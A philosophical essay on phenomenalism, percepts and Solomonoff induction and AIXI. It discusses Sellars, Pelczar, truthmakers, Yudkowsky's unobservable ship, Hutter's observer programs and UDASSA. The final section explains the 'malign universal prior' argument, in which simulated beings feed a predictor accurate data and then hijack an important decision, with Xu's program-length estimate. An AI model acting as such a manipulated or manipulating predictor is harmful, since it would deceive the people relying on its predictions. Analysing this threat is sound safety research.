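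Every environment assigns probabilities to the next percept after every possible history, so in one sense there is always a rule stated in percepts and actions alone. But a complete history never happens twice, so nobody could learn such a rule by collecting instances of it. The agent can learn it because a short program covers a vast number of histories, and the ones that have already happened are evidence about the rest. (In the construction that lists environments, the order of the list serves the same purpose.) Hidden states therefore help with Sellars's problem about induction, even though premise 2 does not depend on them.

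Sellars's point about choosing the right patterns is harder to dismiss. AIXI considers every program, so no one has to pick out the promising patterns in advance. But it gives more weight to short programs, which helps it predict well early on only if the percepts have a short description on the chosen machine. That is an assumption about the world. It is far weaker than knowing where the bookcase is, and most people would accept it, but it doesn't come from experience, so Sellars could fairly say that the agent does not start from experience alone.

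Warren disagrees with Sellars about how much order experience contains. A person who snaps their fingers sees, feels and hears the snap at once. Each sense also has structure from moment to moment, and what people will is correlated with what they then experience. Warren supposes that only a billion different experiences are possible in any one second. Ten seconds would then allow 10^90 sequences, and very few of them would show patterns like these, so the patterns need an explanation. A similar counting argument applies to programs. Fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 binary digits have a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string, because there are too few programs that short.

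A sceptic will reply that a patterned sequence is no less probable than any particular messy one, and that some sequence had to occur. Warren answers that people could specify the patterns in advance, whereas they can describe a random sequence only after seeing it. Program length makes this distinction precise, since a short program is a specification that someone could have written before the data arrived.

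This is a good argument that experience is ordered. But several of Warren's illustrations mention pianos, rooms and turning one's head, as Sellars would expect. Warren also infers an external world as the best explanation of the patterns, rather than trying to build the world out of them. An agent whose leading programs contain a house has done something similar. It avoids Sellars's objection by using hypotheses about more than experience, which Sellars, a realist, thought people have to do.

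### Percepts and sense-data

Premise 2 would fail if the percepts themselves introduced the equivalence. If a percept were a sense-datum that really was red, its redness might be connected in meaning with the redness of walls. Warren proposes such a connection, on which an object is red just in case it would cause ordinary observers in normal conditions to be directly aware of a suitably associated sense-datum that is red in the sense-data use of the word. This definition mentions observers and normal conditions, so a phenomenalist couldn't use it without more work, but Warren is not a phenomenalist. An agent that assumed such a definition would be relying on a claim about meaning.

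Schwarz's robot does without one. It might search for mushrooms using a grid of light sensors. A small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a larger cube further away, and a red cube in white light can produce the same signal as a white cube in red light. The robot stores how likely each signal is given each state of its surroundings, applies Bayes' rule, and can revise the stored probabilities as it learns. If it instead used a fixed probability for each cause given the signal, perhaps based on how often the causes occur, each new signal would wipe out what it had already learned about which cause was likelier.

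A robot looking at a tablecloth in a dim room might assign a probability of 1/3 each to red, green and blue. It then receives a signal to which it assigns a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. After the signal, the probability of green is 1/2, and red and blue are at 1/4 each. A second look from the same place should change very little, because the robot already expects to get the same signal again. A method that just raised the probability of green after every greenish signal would count the same evidence twice.

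This calculation does not depend on what the signal is like. Schwarz says that the robot could label its signals "A", "B" and "C". If engineers replaced the light sensors with ones that worked differently, they would have to change which signal went with which label, but they might leave the robot's beliefs about mushrooms unchanged. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (Schwarz 2019) applies the same idea to nerves. A signal may involve the release of the chemical glutamate, but a system that is unsure whether glutamate is being released will still be unsure after receiving the signal, because the label implies nothing about its cause.

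AIXI's percepts are labels in this sense. If an engineer swapped every 0 and 1 in the observations, each program would need only a short extra instruction to swap them back. As with the choice of universal machine, enough data would outweigh the difference. Percepts therefore lack the redness that might have linked a sense-datum in meaning to a red wall.

Percepts and sense-data may belong to different stages of processing. Warren places sense-data after a great deal of unconscious processing, whereas the digits from AIXI's camera are usually raw input. Schwarz thinks that the brain's general model of the world also receives processed input, because raw input has too many possible patterns to be practical. For example, a million light sensors that each distinguish ten kinds of light have 10^1,000,000 possible patterns. A designer could likewise use the output of an image processor as AIXI's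 percept. Premise 2 would remain true, since the agent would still treat the input as a label.

Schwarz also uses these labels to explain why people believe in special facts about experience. A system of this kind becomes certain of its label whenever a signal arrives, and no physical fact that it knows settles which label it will get. If it could talk, it might well conclude that experience reveals non-physical facts, even in a purely physical world. Schwarz thinks that we are in the same situation and that the conclusion is mistaken. If he is right, a theory of evidence can keep the role that sense-data played without supposing that sense-data exist, and AIXI is an example. The explanation is speculative as an account of human brains, but premise 2 needs only the part about robots.

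### Asking the agent about the wall

Premise 3 is true as a general rule, but whether a system needs a claim depends on what people want it to do. AIXI can predict without translating anything. But its designer may want to know whether the wall is red, and AIXI assigns no probability to that claim because all its probabilities are about percepts.

The designer could define the wall as red when the camera would record red if pointed at it. This translation fails as Lewis's did. Once the owner of the thousand rooms has changed the lamps, it gives the wrong answer for most of the red walls. The agent's predictions may still be perfect, because the mistake is in the designer's definition.

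A better approach is to look inside the programs. In the hypothesis about the rooms, the designer can read off the colour of the wall because a person wrote the table and labelled its columns. Most of AIXI's programs would have no labels. Two of them might store the colour in different ways, and a third might calculate the motions of particles and contain nothing that obviously counts as a wall. The designer therefore needs a rule for reading each program. Chisholm's argument doesn't apply to such a rule, because the rule connects physical statements with states of a program, not with experiences. But the designer can't get the rule from the prior or from any percept.

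Schwarz avoids this work by building the vocabulary in. The robot's database contains sentences such as "there is a mushroom to the left", each with a probability that depends on the signals. The links between sentences and signals are flexible, and no sentence means the same as any set of signals. But the links must be sensible, because with strange enough starting probabilities the robot could treat the look of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue, or that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. Schwarz accepts that there must be some limits on the starting probabilities but leaves open where they come from. They might be basic rules of rationality, or part of what makes a brain state a belief about red things.

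So designers who want answers about walls need something AIXI lacks. A link of the kind Schwarz describes would be enough, and it requires much less than translation. The argument from premises 1 to 3 therefore works for prediction if premise 1 leaves out Sellars. It does not establish anything about other uses, such as an agent whose goals concern walls rather than percepts.

### What is left after giving up translation

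Someone who gives up translation can still be a phenomenalist or a realist. Warren, a realist, starts from sense-data and argues that their patterns support a world that is largely independent of the observer, fairly stable and fairly uniform, and that contains the observer's body. Warren thinks that later discoveries strengthen the case. Most people never notice the blind spot in each eye until they read about it, and then they can make a black dot on a page disappear. A theory of the eye predicted this gap in experience, which no one would have expected from the simple idea of a world of stable objects. In a program, extra code for the eye would be justified in the same way, by predicting percepts that the program would otherwise miss.

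By contrast, Pelczar's book *Phenomenalism: A Metaphysics of Chance and Experience* (2023) develops the view that physical things are potentials, or tendencies, for experience. According to Riley's critical review, *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism* (2023), the book uses conditional probabilities to update Mill's possibilities of sensation and describes an ideal space-time with enough observers to occupy every possible point of view. Pelczar argues that phenomenalism explains and predicts the regularities in experience as well as realism does, with fewer assumptions.

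Riley thinks that all this is unnecessary. He reads Mill as only redescribing the physical world, so that Mill's description and the physical one are equivalent. Riley grants that an apple can taste different to someone with a fever or on drugs, but does not think this is a problem for phenomenalism in particular. He dismisses the problem too quickly, because a fever is a physical condition like the blue lamp, and a phenomenalist who says that the two descriptions are equivalent still has to redescribe it. The problem is less serious for Pelczar, who does not claim that they are equivalent.

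Smithson (2025) takes an intermediate position in *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects*, constructing things like tables from potentials for experience but assuming that an underlying physical reality causes those potentials. Pelczar sees no need for such a reality.

The Solomonoff prior does not help to choose between these views. Warren and Pelczar could use the same program, with the same house in it, to predict the same percepts. Warren would say that the house in the program describes a house, and Pelczar would say that it is a way to keep track of tendencies for experience. Neither interpretation makes the program longer. Pelczar would therefore need another way to count assumptions to support the claim that phenomenalism needs fewer, and Warren would need something besides short programs to support the claim to have the better explanation.

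## What a program says about things no one observes

Warren and Pelczar agree that houses exist but disagree about what a house is, and the disagreement matters most for things nobody is observing. For a phenomenalist, an unseen rock amounts to the experiences people would have if they went to see it. Critics objected that something must make it true that people would have those experiences. A program, by contrast, can store a rock's state and keep computing it while no camera points at the rock. So it isn't obvious that an agent whose hypotheses are programs is a phenomenalist, even though it learns only from percepts.

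### Conditionals with nothing to make them true

"There is a table next door" is a categorical sentence, which describes how things are. The phenomenalist replaces it with hypothetical sentences about what someone would see if they went next door. Isaiah Berlin attacked this replacement in *Empirical Propositions and Hypothetical Statements* (1950). According to *Isaiah Berlin's Anti-Reductionism* (Yumatle, 2012), he held that no such replacement is in general a correct analysis, given how people ordinarily speak, because categorical sentences direct attention to things and events in a way that other sentences do not. Similarly, he argued that someone who says it rained yesterday does not usually mean that there is evidence today of yesterday's rain.

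This is another argument about meaning, so a phenomenalist like Pelczar, who makes no claim about meaning, can accept it. The question of what makes the phenomenalist's conditionals true is harder to set aside. In *An introduction to truthmakers*, the philosopher David Armstrong (2009) recalls that he and Charlie Martin settled on this question in the late 1950s, when they were looking for the best way to argue against phenomenalism.

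The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* gives the example of a rock on the dark side of the moon that nobody has ever observed. The phenomenalist holds that if you went there, you would have a rock-like sensory impression. A realist can say that the rock makes this true, at least in part. A phenomenalist who believes only in actual impressions cannot point to anything comparable that makes it true, because nobody has had an impression of the rock.

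A phenomenalist could accept the conditional as a brute truth, one that nothing makes true. Some philosophers who take Armstrong's question seriously allow such truths. For example, "There are no merlions" seems to be true because of what doesn't exist, since no collection of animals guarantees that there isn't a merlion somewhere else. But the conditional about the rock does not look like a truth about an absence, so the phenomenalist would still have to explain why it needs nothing to make it true.

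Pelczar instead holds that potentials for experience exist and that nothing underlies them. A wine glass has the potential to shatter because of how its atoms are arranged. A radon atom has about a 50 per cent chance of decaying within four days, and Pelczar writes that, as far as we know, nothing grounds or explains this. He likens the potential for experiences of an unseen rock to the radon atom's potential to decay.

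He supports this with an imaginary world in which each radon atom has a 90 per cent chance of decaying within four days but, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, only about half of them do. The same events happen there as here, yet the chances are different, so the events cannot determine the chances. If ten atoms each had a 90 per cent chance of decaying, the probability that exactly five would decay would be about 0.15 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent if each had an even chance. Five decays out of ten are therefore possible in either case.

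Anyone who thinks that chances only summarize how often things happen will deny that the imaginary world is possible. The physics also supports Pelczar less than he suggests. The forces inside a nucleus largely explain why some isotopes decay in days and others in billions of years, although that explanation itself ends in probabilities. And the potential to decay at least belongs to an atom. Armstrong insisted that a power must belong to something, and that this something cannot just be more powers. The radon example may show that a potential can exist without a deeper ground, but not that it can exist without belonging to anything.

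Pelczar can still explain one unseen thing by another. He accepts, for example, that the Mississippi delta exists because the river has dropped silt there for thousands of years, though he takes both the delta and the river to be potentials for experience. The conditionals that make up his world are therefore connected. The remaining disagreement is whether something else must underlie the whole system of potentials.

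### Two readings of a hypothesis

Suppose one of AIXI's programs stores the rock's position and shape, as the program for the house stored a floor plan. These numbers determine what a camera sent around the moon would record from any side. Within the program, the stored position and shape therefore answer Armstrong's question about what lies behind all these conditionals.

Whether this answer is also about the moon depends on how people interpret the program. On the instrumental reading, a program is only its outputs, and its stored representation of the rock is a device for calculating them. The conditionals then have no more basis than Mill's did. On the realist reading, the program's internal states describe a world, and its share of the total weight is the probability that the world is like that. In a comment on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), by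 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader expresses the realist reading as a task, to "deduce what program is running your environment".

The agent might send the camera to the rock, so evidence could still favour one program over another. The readings differ more clearly for things no camera could ever reach.

### A ship beyond all observation

Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) describes a ship that leaves for a faraway supercluster at nearly the speed of light. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, then by the time the ship arrives, no message from it can ever reach home. Yudkowsky asks whether the ship still exists at that point.

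Imagine two programs that fit all the agent's percepts so far. Program K keeps computing the ship for as long as the program runs. Program D is the same except for an extra 30 bits of code, which delete the ship as soon as nothing it does could affect any later percept, whatever the agent does. The two are percept-equivalent, meaning that they give the same percepts for every sequence of actions. K starts with 2^30 times the weight of D, so the prior odds are about 1.07 billion to 1. After any history of percepts,

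posterior odds = prior odds × P(percepts | K) / P(percepts | D) = 2^30 × 1.

The two probabilities are always equal, so the odds never change. If D instead deleted the ship a day too early, while a telescope could still see it, the agent could look for the ship and rule out one of the programs.

D's extra rule has to refer to the agent, whereas ordinary laws of physics do not refer to anyone in particular. If the agent were on board the ship, the rule would keep the ship and sooner or later delete the Earth. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a photon sent into empty space vanished just when he could no longer interact with it, its behavior would have to depend on his caring about it.

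Yudkowsky argues that Solomonoff induction penalizes the length of a program's code, not the memory it uses, so D isn't simpler just because it describes a world with less in it. Once a program describes how matter behaves, a billion more galaxies can follow from the same few lines. He adds that a version of Occam's razor that counted galaxies would often have been wrong, since the universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought. Matter whose exact starting positions the program has to list is an exception, because the list adds to the program's length.

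He distinguishes two kinds of belief about unobservable things. The continued existence of the ship is an implied invisible, since it follows from laws that people have tested on things they can see. An additional invisible is something the laws do not imply, such as a speck of dust that absorbed the photon on its way out. His later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* gives the example of a claim that on 22 March 2003, particles in the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody could ever test this claim, but he considers it meaningful and false, contrary to Ayer's verification principle. A program that included the cake would need extra code for the date, the place and the recipe.

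Yudkowsky first says he believes in the photon because it is simpler for the photon to go on existing. He then decides this is not quite right, because the belief follows from well-tested laws and needs no probability of its own. One reader asked how the two explanations differ, and they may not differ much. "Energy is conserved" and "energy is conserved wherever it could make a difference to this agent" have passed the same tests. Only the first implies that the ship still exists, and its simplicity is the only reason to prefer it.

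That is a good reason for anyone who thinks simpler laws are more likely to be true. But the usual defence of short programs is that an agent which favours them will predict well, and this gives no reason to prefer K to D, because D predicts exactly as well. Other seemingly reasonable measures of simplicity could also change the odds. Another reader of the essay wondered whether the prior should slightly penalise memory use as well as code length. That might make D more probable relative to K, since deleting the ship frees some memory.

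The choice of universal machine matters too. A contrived machine could delete anything beyond the agent's reach unless the program contained an instruction not to. If that instruction took 30 bits, the odds would be 2^30 to 1 in favour of deletion. Unlike with ordinary predictions, no amount of data can outweigh the choice of machine here.

### Two ways to write the same prior

The realist needs K and D to be separate hypotheses, and whether they are depends on how one writes the prior. Of the two forms that Wyeth and Hutter give, the first is a sum over programs:

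ξ(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum includes each program p that outputs the percepts e₁ to e_t when it reads the actions a₁ to a_t. The second is a sum over environments:

ξ(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t) = Σ w_i · ν_i(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t),

where w_i is the weight of the environment ν_i. Since the two forms agree up to constant factors, neither can ever fall below some fixed fraction of the other.

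In the first form, K and D are two entries. If K is ℓ bits long, they contribute

2^(−ℓ) + 2^(−ℓ−30) = 2^(−ℓ) · (1 + 2^(−30)).

In the second form, the two programs are the same environment, because they give the same percepts for every sequence of actions. If a list includes that environment twice, we can replace the two entries with one that has their combined weight, and every prediction will stay the same. The combined weight doesn't show how much came from the program with the ship.

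For sequences without actions, Sterkenburg reports a theorem that every prior built from programs exactly equals some weighted mixture of probability distributions, and that the reverse holds for suitable machines and weights. The random input that defines such a prior doesn't have to come from a fair coin. Suppose the coin lands on 1 three-quarters of the time, and program D is program K with a block of 30 bits added. If those bits are all 1s, the odds in favour of K are (4/3)^30, or about 5,600 to 1. If they are all 0s, the odds are 4^30, or about 10^18 to 1. The fair-coin figure of 2^30 therefore depends on one way of writing the prior, and Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs is what makes the method reliable.

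Sterkenburg also shows that we can treat each entry in the mixture as a forecaster rather than a hypothesis about where the data come from. The bound then limits how far the mixture's total loss can exceed that of any one forecaster. It holds on every sequence, even if none of the forecasters describes the source of the data correctly.

The realist can keep the program form and add a rule for reading it. Let r(p) be 1 if program p contains a ship at the relevant time, and 0 if it does not. Then

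P(the ship exists) = Σ r(p) · 2^(−ℓ(p)) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where both sums run over the programs that fit the history. With only K and D to consider, the answer is 2^30 / (2^30 + 1), which is very close to certainty. This is a perfectly good probability, but the agent never uses it to predict anything, and the second form of the prior has no place for r.

### Predictions without an ontology

Critics of the realist reading deny that the method supplies any such rule. A program's instructions, such as "add 1 to register A", concern the machine that runs it. Even in physics, the mathematics does not fix its own interpretation. F = ma and P = IV both set one quantity equal to the product of two others, and students learn from their teachers that the first is about force and the second about electrical power. These critics hold that Solomonoff induction yields only predictions, and that any ontology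 comes from the people who interpret the programs.

It is also unclear whether to take some features of a program literally. If a program rounds its numbers, is space discrete in the world it describes, or is the rounding a shortcut? If it uses a fixed rule to generate random-looking digits, does it describe a world without chance? A person who writes a simulation can answer such questions by explaining what they meant, but nobody wrote the programs in AIXI's sum.

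The ship raises the same kind of problem. Some programming languages use lazy evaluation, computing a quantity only when the output depends on it. A universal machine that worked this way could run K's code with no deletion rule and still stop computing the ship once no percept depended on it. The laws in the code would still imply that the ship exists, but the machine's memory would no longer represent it. The realist therefore has to decide whether a hypothesis describes what its code implies or what the machine computes when it runs the code. Yudkowsky's argument from laws favours the first, which requires more than reading the program's internal states.

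Scientists face a similar difficulty with their own equations, yet most of them believe in electrons. So the critics have shown that the realist reading needs a rule of interpretation, not that it is wrong. The designer who wanted to know the colour of the wall needed such a rule too.

### Narrower than phenomenalism

Pelczar appears to support the view that an agent on the instrumental reading must be a phenomenalist. He holds that two theories posit the same physical things if no possible observation could count for one and against the other. He notes that physicists stopped arguing over Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics once von Neumann proved them empirically equivalent. He compares such theories to two maps of the Earth that contain the same information but look different because one splits Australia in two at its edges.

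K and D are not equivalent in this sense, however. They agree about one agent's percepts, but Pelczar's test covers every possible observation, including a passenger's. K's world has a potential for experiences of the ship's cabin, while D's world loses that potential when the ship disappears. Pelczar can therefore believe that the ship still exists, just as Mill believed that Calcutta existed when he was not perceiving it.

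The second form of the prior cannot express this difference, because it contains conditionals only about what one agent would receive. A phenomenalist like Pelczar holds that potentials for experience are all that exists, but using this prior does not commit an agent to the view that its conditionals are all that exists. The agent therefore shares the phenomenalist's evidence but not the phenomenalist's theory of the world. Its designer may still care which reading is right, since Yudkowsky goes on to ask in his essay whether the colony would be worth founding for the sake of the people who would live there.

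### What trained predictors compute

AIXI averages over every program, but a trained neural network is one particular program, and researchers can look inside it. Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network never received a picture of the board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, which read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, which shows that the network used this information in its predictions.

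This is good evidence that training on predictions alone can produce states that track something outside the data. But the researchers already knew what an Othello board was and used that knowledge to label the examples for the probes, so they supplied the rule of interpretation that the critics say the prior lacks.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee such states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it learned to do well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to rely on shortcuts that suited particular tasks.

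They also tested networks trained on Othello. When they trained one of these to reconstruct the board, it sometimes got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This resembles the merging of K and D, except that two Othello boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so a network that confuses them can eventually make errors. Similarly, an ellipse fits the path of an undisturbed planet as well as Newton's law does, until another large body passes close by. More varied data could expose either mistake, but no data could show whether a network had kept track of the ship.

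## Perceptual relativity and the cost of locating the observer

Newton's law describes how the planets move around the Sun, but to predict where Mars will appear tonight, an astronomer also needs to know the time, where the telescope is and which way it points. Chisholm made a similar point against Lewis, arguing that "this wall is red" implies nothing about experience without added facts about the lighting and the state of the observer. A program that computes a whole world needs similar additions before it can output a percept, so Chisholm's problem may arise again for any agent whose hypotheses describe worlds.

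### World programs and observer programs

Hutter deals with this by dividing a hypothesis into two programs. The world program, q, computes a history of the universe, which we can picture as a detailed three-dimensional film that starts at the big bang. The observer program, s, takes this film as its input and extracts one observer's percepts. In symbols,

o = UTM(s, UTM(q)),

where UTM is the universal machine that runs both programs and o is the resulting string of percepts. Hutter's standard observer is a video camera, and s has to contain its location, its orientation and what it is able to detect. Electrons and quasars need no special treatment, because the camera only ever films the dial or screen of an instrument.

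A theory with no observer program can be true and still useless. Hutter's most extreme example is the string 11011100101…, made by writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). A very short program can print this string, which contains every finite pattern of binary digits, including a description of our universe if a finite string can describe it. But no one can use the string to predict anything without specifying a place in it. For example, an observer who knew they were at the centre of the passage 001011011 could expect to see 0010 on the left and 1011 on the right.

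Specifying our universe's place in the list is about as hard as describing the universe in full. For example, the pattern 10110110 is 182 in binary, so it is the 182nd number in the list. But a program that goes to the 182nd number has to contain 182, which is the pattern itself. The pattern may also appear earlier by chance, but for most long patterns this saves very little. Hutter calls such a theory a theory of nothing. He also considers a program that runs every possible program, including the one for our universe if our universe is computable. To find our universe in the output, the observer program has to contain the program for our universe, so the whole hypothesis is slightly longer than an ordinary physical theory.

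Hutter therefore counts both parts. Among the pairs whose output matches all the percepts so far, his rule selects the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

Known physical theories leave out some observations and get others slightly wrong, so he adds the length of a table of corrections. For a theory that gives only probabilities, he adds the number of bits needed to record what happened, which is one bit for each toss of a fair coin.

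Hutter then estimates how many bits a program needs to locate a human observer. On his rough count, about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, and a program could number them in order of formation. The Sun's number then takes about 75 bits, since 2^75 is a little more than 3 × 10^22. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might take a tenth of that. Even then, locating the observer would add less than 1 per cent to the program's length. He takes this to justify theories on which the universe is vast and we occupy no special place in it.

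The 111 bits cover only the three numbers, however. A film of particles has no labels on the stars and people, so s also needs either code that recognizes them or a set of coordinates. It then needs code that turns the state of an eye or a camera into digits. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, emphasizes that an observer program does more than copy part of the film, and may do any amount of computing to extract what it needs. Leuenberger proposes that it extract the state of the whole brain, since damage to the visual cortex can change what a person experiences while the signals from the eyes stay the same. That would make s longer, but the pair would still be far shorter than a direct description of the brain, whose memory Leuenberger estimates at a petabyte or more.

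### What happens to Chisholm's conditions

The building with a thousand rooms shows how closely this resembles the old problem. Suppose q computes the building, including the colour of every wall and lamp, and s specifies one room and points the camera at its wall. Naming one room in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The percept depends on the lamp, the direction of the camera and the type of sensor as well as the colour of the wall. Lewis had to include such conditions in his conditionals, but he could not do so without mentioning physical things.

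A programmer can write the conditions of observation into the hypothesis, and each one only makes it longer. The lamp goes in the world program, because it is one more object in the simulated world, and the direction and sensor type go in the observer program. Neither program has to describe these conditions in terms of experience, so Lewis's regress of translations never starts.

The same approach solves the phenomenalist's problem of distinguishing two libraries that look the same inside. An observer program can specify the right library by its coordinates in the computed world, so it doesn't need a sensory route to it. If the libraries are exactly alike, two observer programs will produce the same percepts while the observer stays inside, and the agent can remain unsure which program is correct.

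The agent can make predictions while it is still unsure which room it is in. Suppose, for simplicity, that the observer programs for all thousand rooms are equally long, so each has a thousandth of the weight. The agent then gets the same probabilities as before for a black percept from the wall, 4 per cent at first and 50 per cent once the white card has looked blue. It learns about its lamp by narrowing down the rooms it could be in.

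In this example, Lewis's "probably" also has a definite meaning, a share of the total weight of the pairs that fit the data. That meaning depends on a prior over rooms, which Lewis would have had to justify from experience alone.

### Cai and the two bridges

Percepts are evidence about the combined output of q and s, not about either program separately, so different pairs of programs can fit the same percepts. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), which draws on notes by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an agent called Cai in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and Cai is the centre tile. At each step Cai receives four colours, one from each neighbouring tile, in the order south, west, north, east. The colours are cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M). So far Cai has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY.

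To explain this, Cai needs laws for the tiles and also a rule that links tiles to colours. If the agent treats the linking rule as an uncertain belief that it can revise, Bensinger calls it a bridge hypothesis. Two hypotheses fit all sixteen colours:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. | Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades. |
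| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. |
| Why the north looked cyan at the third step | The tile had turned black. | The tile was grey. |
| Next percept | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics. Applying each set of laws once more gives the last row of the table. The two predictions differ in the second colour, so Cai can find out which hypothesis is wrong by waiting for the next colour from the west.

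Until then, Cai's expectations depend on how heavily its prior penalizes complexity in the physics and in the bridge. If it penalizes a bit of bridge more than a bit of physics, A becomes more probable and Cai leans towards yellow. If it penalizes them equally, B may be more probable. Bensinger warns against both extremes. An agent that doesn't penalize complex bridges at all could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. An agent that insists on the simplest possible bridge will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. That world is close to Berkeley's, in which a table is a collection of ideas.

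Other pairs of hypotheses always predict the same percepts. Suppose we swap black and white throughout the laws of A and also in the bridge, so that black now looks yellow and white looks cyan. Cai still receives the same colours as before. More generally, let f be any reversible way of recoding the film. A world program that outputs the recoded film f(u), paired with an observer program that first undoes f, gives the same percepts as the original pair, so we can choose between the two pairs only by the lengths of their programs.

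Hutter uses these lengths to compare two systems of astronomy, both assumed to fit the astronomical tables of 1600 perfectly. The Sun-centred system needs a longer observer program, because s has to convert positions around the Sun into directions as seen from the Earth. His rule still selects it if its world program is shorter by more than the conversion adds to s. With invented figures, if the Earth-centred pair takes 3,000 + 200 bits and the Sun-centred pair takes 1,500 + 500, the Sun-centred pair is 1,200 bits shorter.

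Hutter mentions that one might try to argue that, if the best pair has a non-trivial world program, this is evidence for an objective reality. But program length gives little reason to reject phenomenalism, because a phenomenalist could replace any pair (q, s) with one whose "universe" is only one observer's experience. The new world program q′ runs q, applies s to the result and outputs only the percepts, and the new observer program s′ copies its input. The new pair gives the same percepts and is longer by at most a fixed number of bits, which are needed to join the two programs and do the copying. Since q′ still computes the stars as an intermediate step, whether the hypothesis includes stars depends on how one reads a program, as it did with the ship. Hutter's own argument does not rest on the size of q, because he lists the existence of an objective world among his assumptions.

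The difference between two percept-equivalent pairs matters only to someone who uses q alone, such as the designer who wants to know the colour of a wall. Some short programs may not divide into a part that computes the world and a part that finds the observer, because the same code could help do both.

A bridge can also connect experience to a computation rather than to a place or a piece of matter. In a comment on *Does SI disfavor computationalism* (2025), a hypothetical mind keeps moving to new kinds of hardware while carrying out the same computation. A bridge from physics to experience would apparently have to grow with every move, whereas a bridge from the computation would need only a way to find it in the new hardware. According to the comment, a theory with physical bridges might also save bits by referring to the same computation each time, which would make it hard to say how the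 two approaches still differ.

### Weighting observers by the cost of finding them

The rooms example assumed that every observer program is equally long. That is false for most ways of writing programs, since the number 1, for example, takes fewer digits to write than 1,000. On a view called UDASSA, this difference in length matters: other things being equal, you are more likely to be an observer whom a short program can locate. The name combines "Universal Distribution", another name for the Solomonoff prior, with "Absolute Self-Selection Assumption". Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s and later rejected it.

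In the example of the thousand rooms, the way the rooms are numbered can greatly change the agent's predictions. Suppose that s names its room in plain binary and that the programs are otherwise the same. Room 1 takes one digit and room 1,000 takes ten, so room 1 gets 2^9, or 512, times the weight of room 1,000. If the 40 rooms where a blue lamp makes a red wall look black are numbers 1 to 40, the agent's probability for a black percept, before it has seen anything, is about 53 per cent. It would be 4 per cent if all the rooms had equal weight. If the owner renumbers the doors so that those 40 rooms come last, the probability falls to under 1 per cent.

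These results are strange because the numbers on the doors don't affect what anyone sees. If an agent in every room accepted a bet at even odds that its wall would look black, 40 would win and 960 would lose. A defender of UDASSA can reply that the shortest way to find an observer would not use door numbers. But whatever it used instead would favour some observers over others who are just as real.

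However, equal weights would not work if the building had infinitely many rooms, because giving every room the same positive probability would make the total infinite. Weights that shrink with program length can still add up to 1, provided that the programs mark where they end. They might also reduce the importance of observers who arise by accident, such as a brain that forms from a random fluctuation in an immense universe, because a program that locates one may have to be very long.

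Nobody knows the shortest program that locates an observer in any realistic case, so conclusions that depend on it can only be tentative. The shortest program depends on the universal machine, and plausible candidate programs weight observers differently. A program that picks a person at random from everyone who exists makes each person less likely as the population grows, while one that reads from a fixed place gives that place the same weight however many people live elsewhere. People who apply UDASSA have to guess which kind of program is shorter, and they can easily guess in favour of the conclusion they already wanted.

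UDASSA can also come close to phenomenalism. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has defended it, describes a version that assigns probabilities directly to experiences without claiming that the computed universe is real. The universe is then only a compact way of keeping track of experiences, like the house in Pelczar's reading of a program. This version goes beyond the Solomonoff prior, which is equally compatible with the computed universe being real.

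### Whether simulated observers are cheaper

If locating an observer adds a lot of complexity to a hypothesis, hypotheses that can locate one more simply have an advantage. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that some hypotheses with this advantage could be dangerous. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses this claim and doubts it.

Suppose someone gives the Solomonoff prior everything a camera has recorded, then uses it to make an important decision. One program computes our universe and then finds the camera. Another computes a simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that their universe is among the programs in the prior, and they want to influence whoever uses it. So they simulate our universe and copy the camera's record to a place that a short observer program would read, such as one cell of a grid at regular intervals.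 They copy it accurately until the decision arrives, then write whatever will lead to the choice they prefer. The observer program is short because the beings have already found the camera. Their work adds no code, since it follows from the laws and starting conditions of their universe.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Programmers have written the rules in as little as 6 bytes. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that would lead to intelligent life, enough to specify an eight-by-eight square of cells, and 2 bytes for the instruction that reads a cell. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000. Hutter's address for one person takes 14 bytes, not counting any physics.

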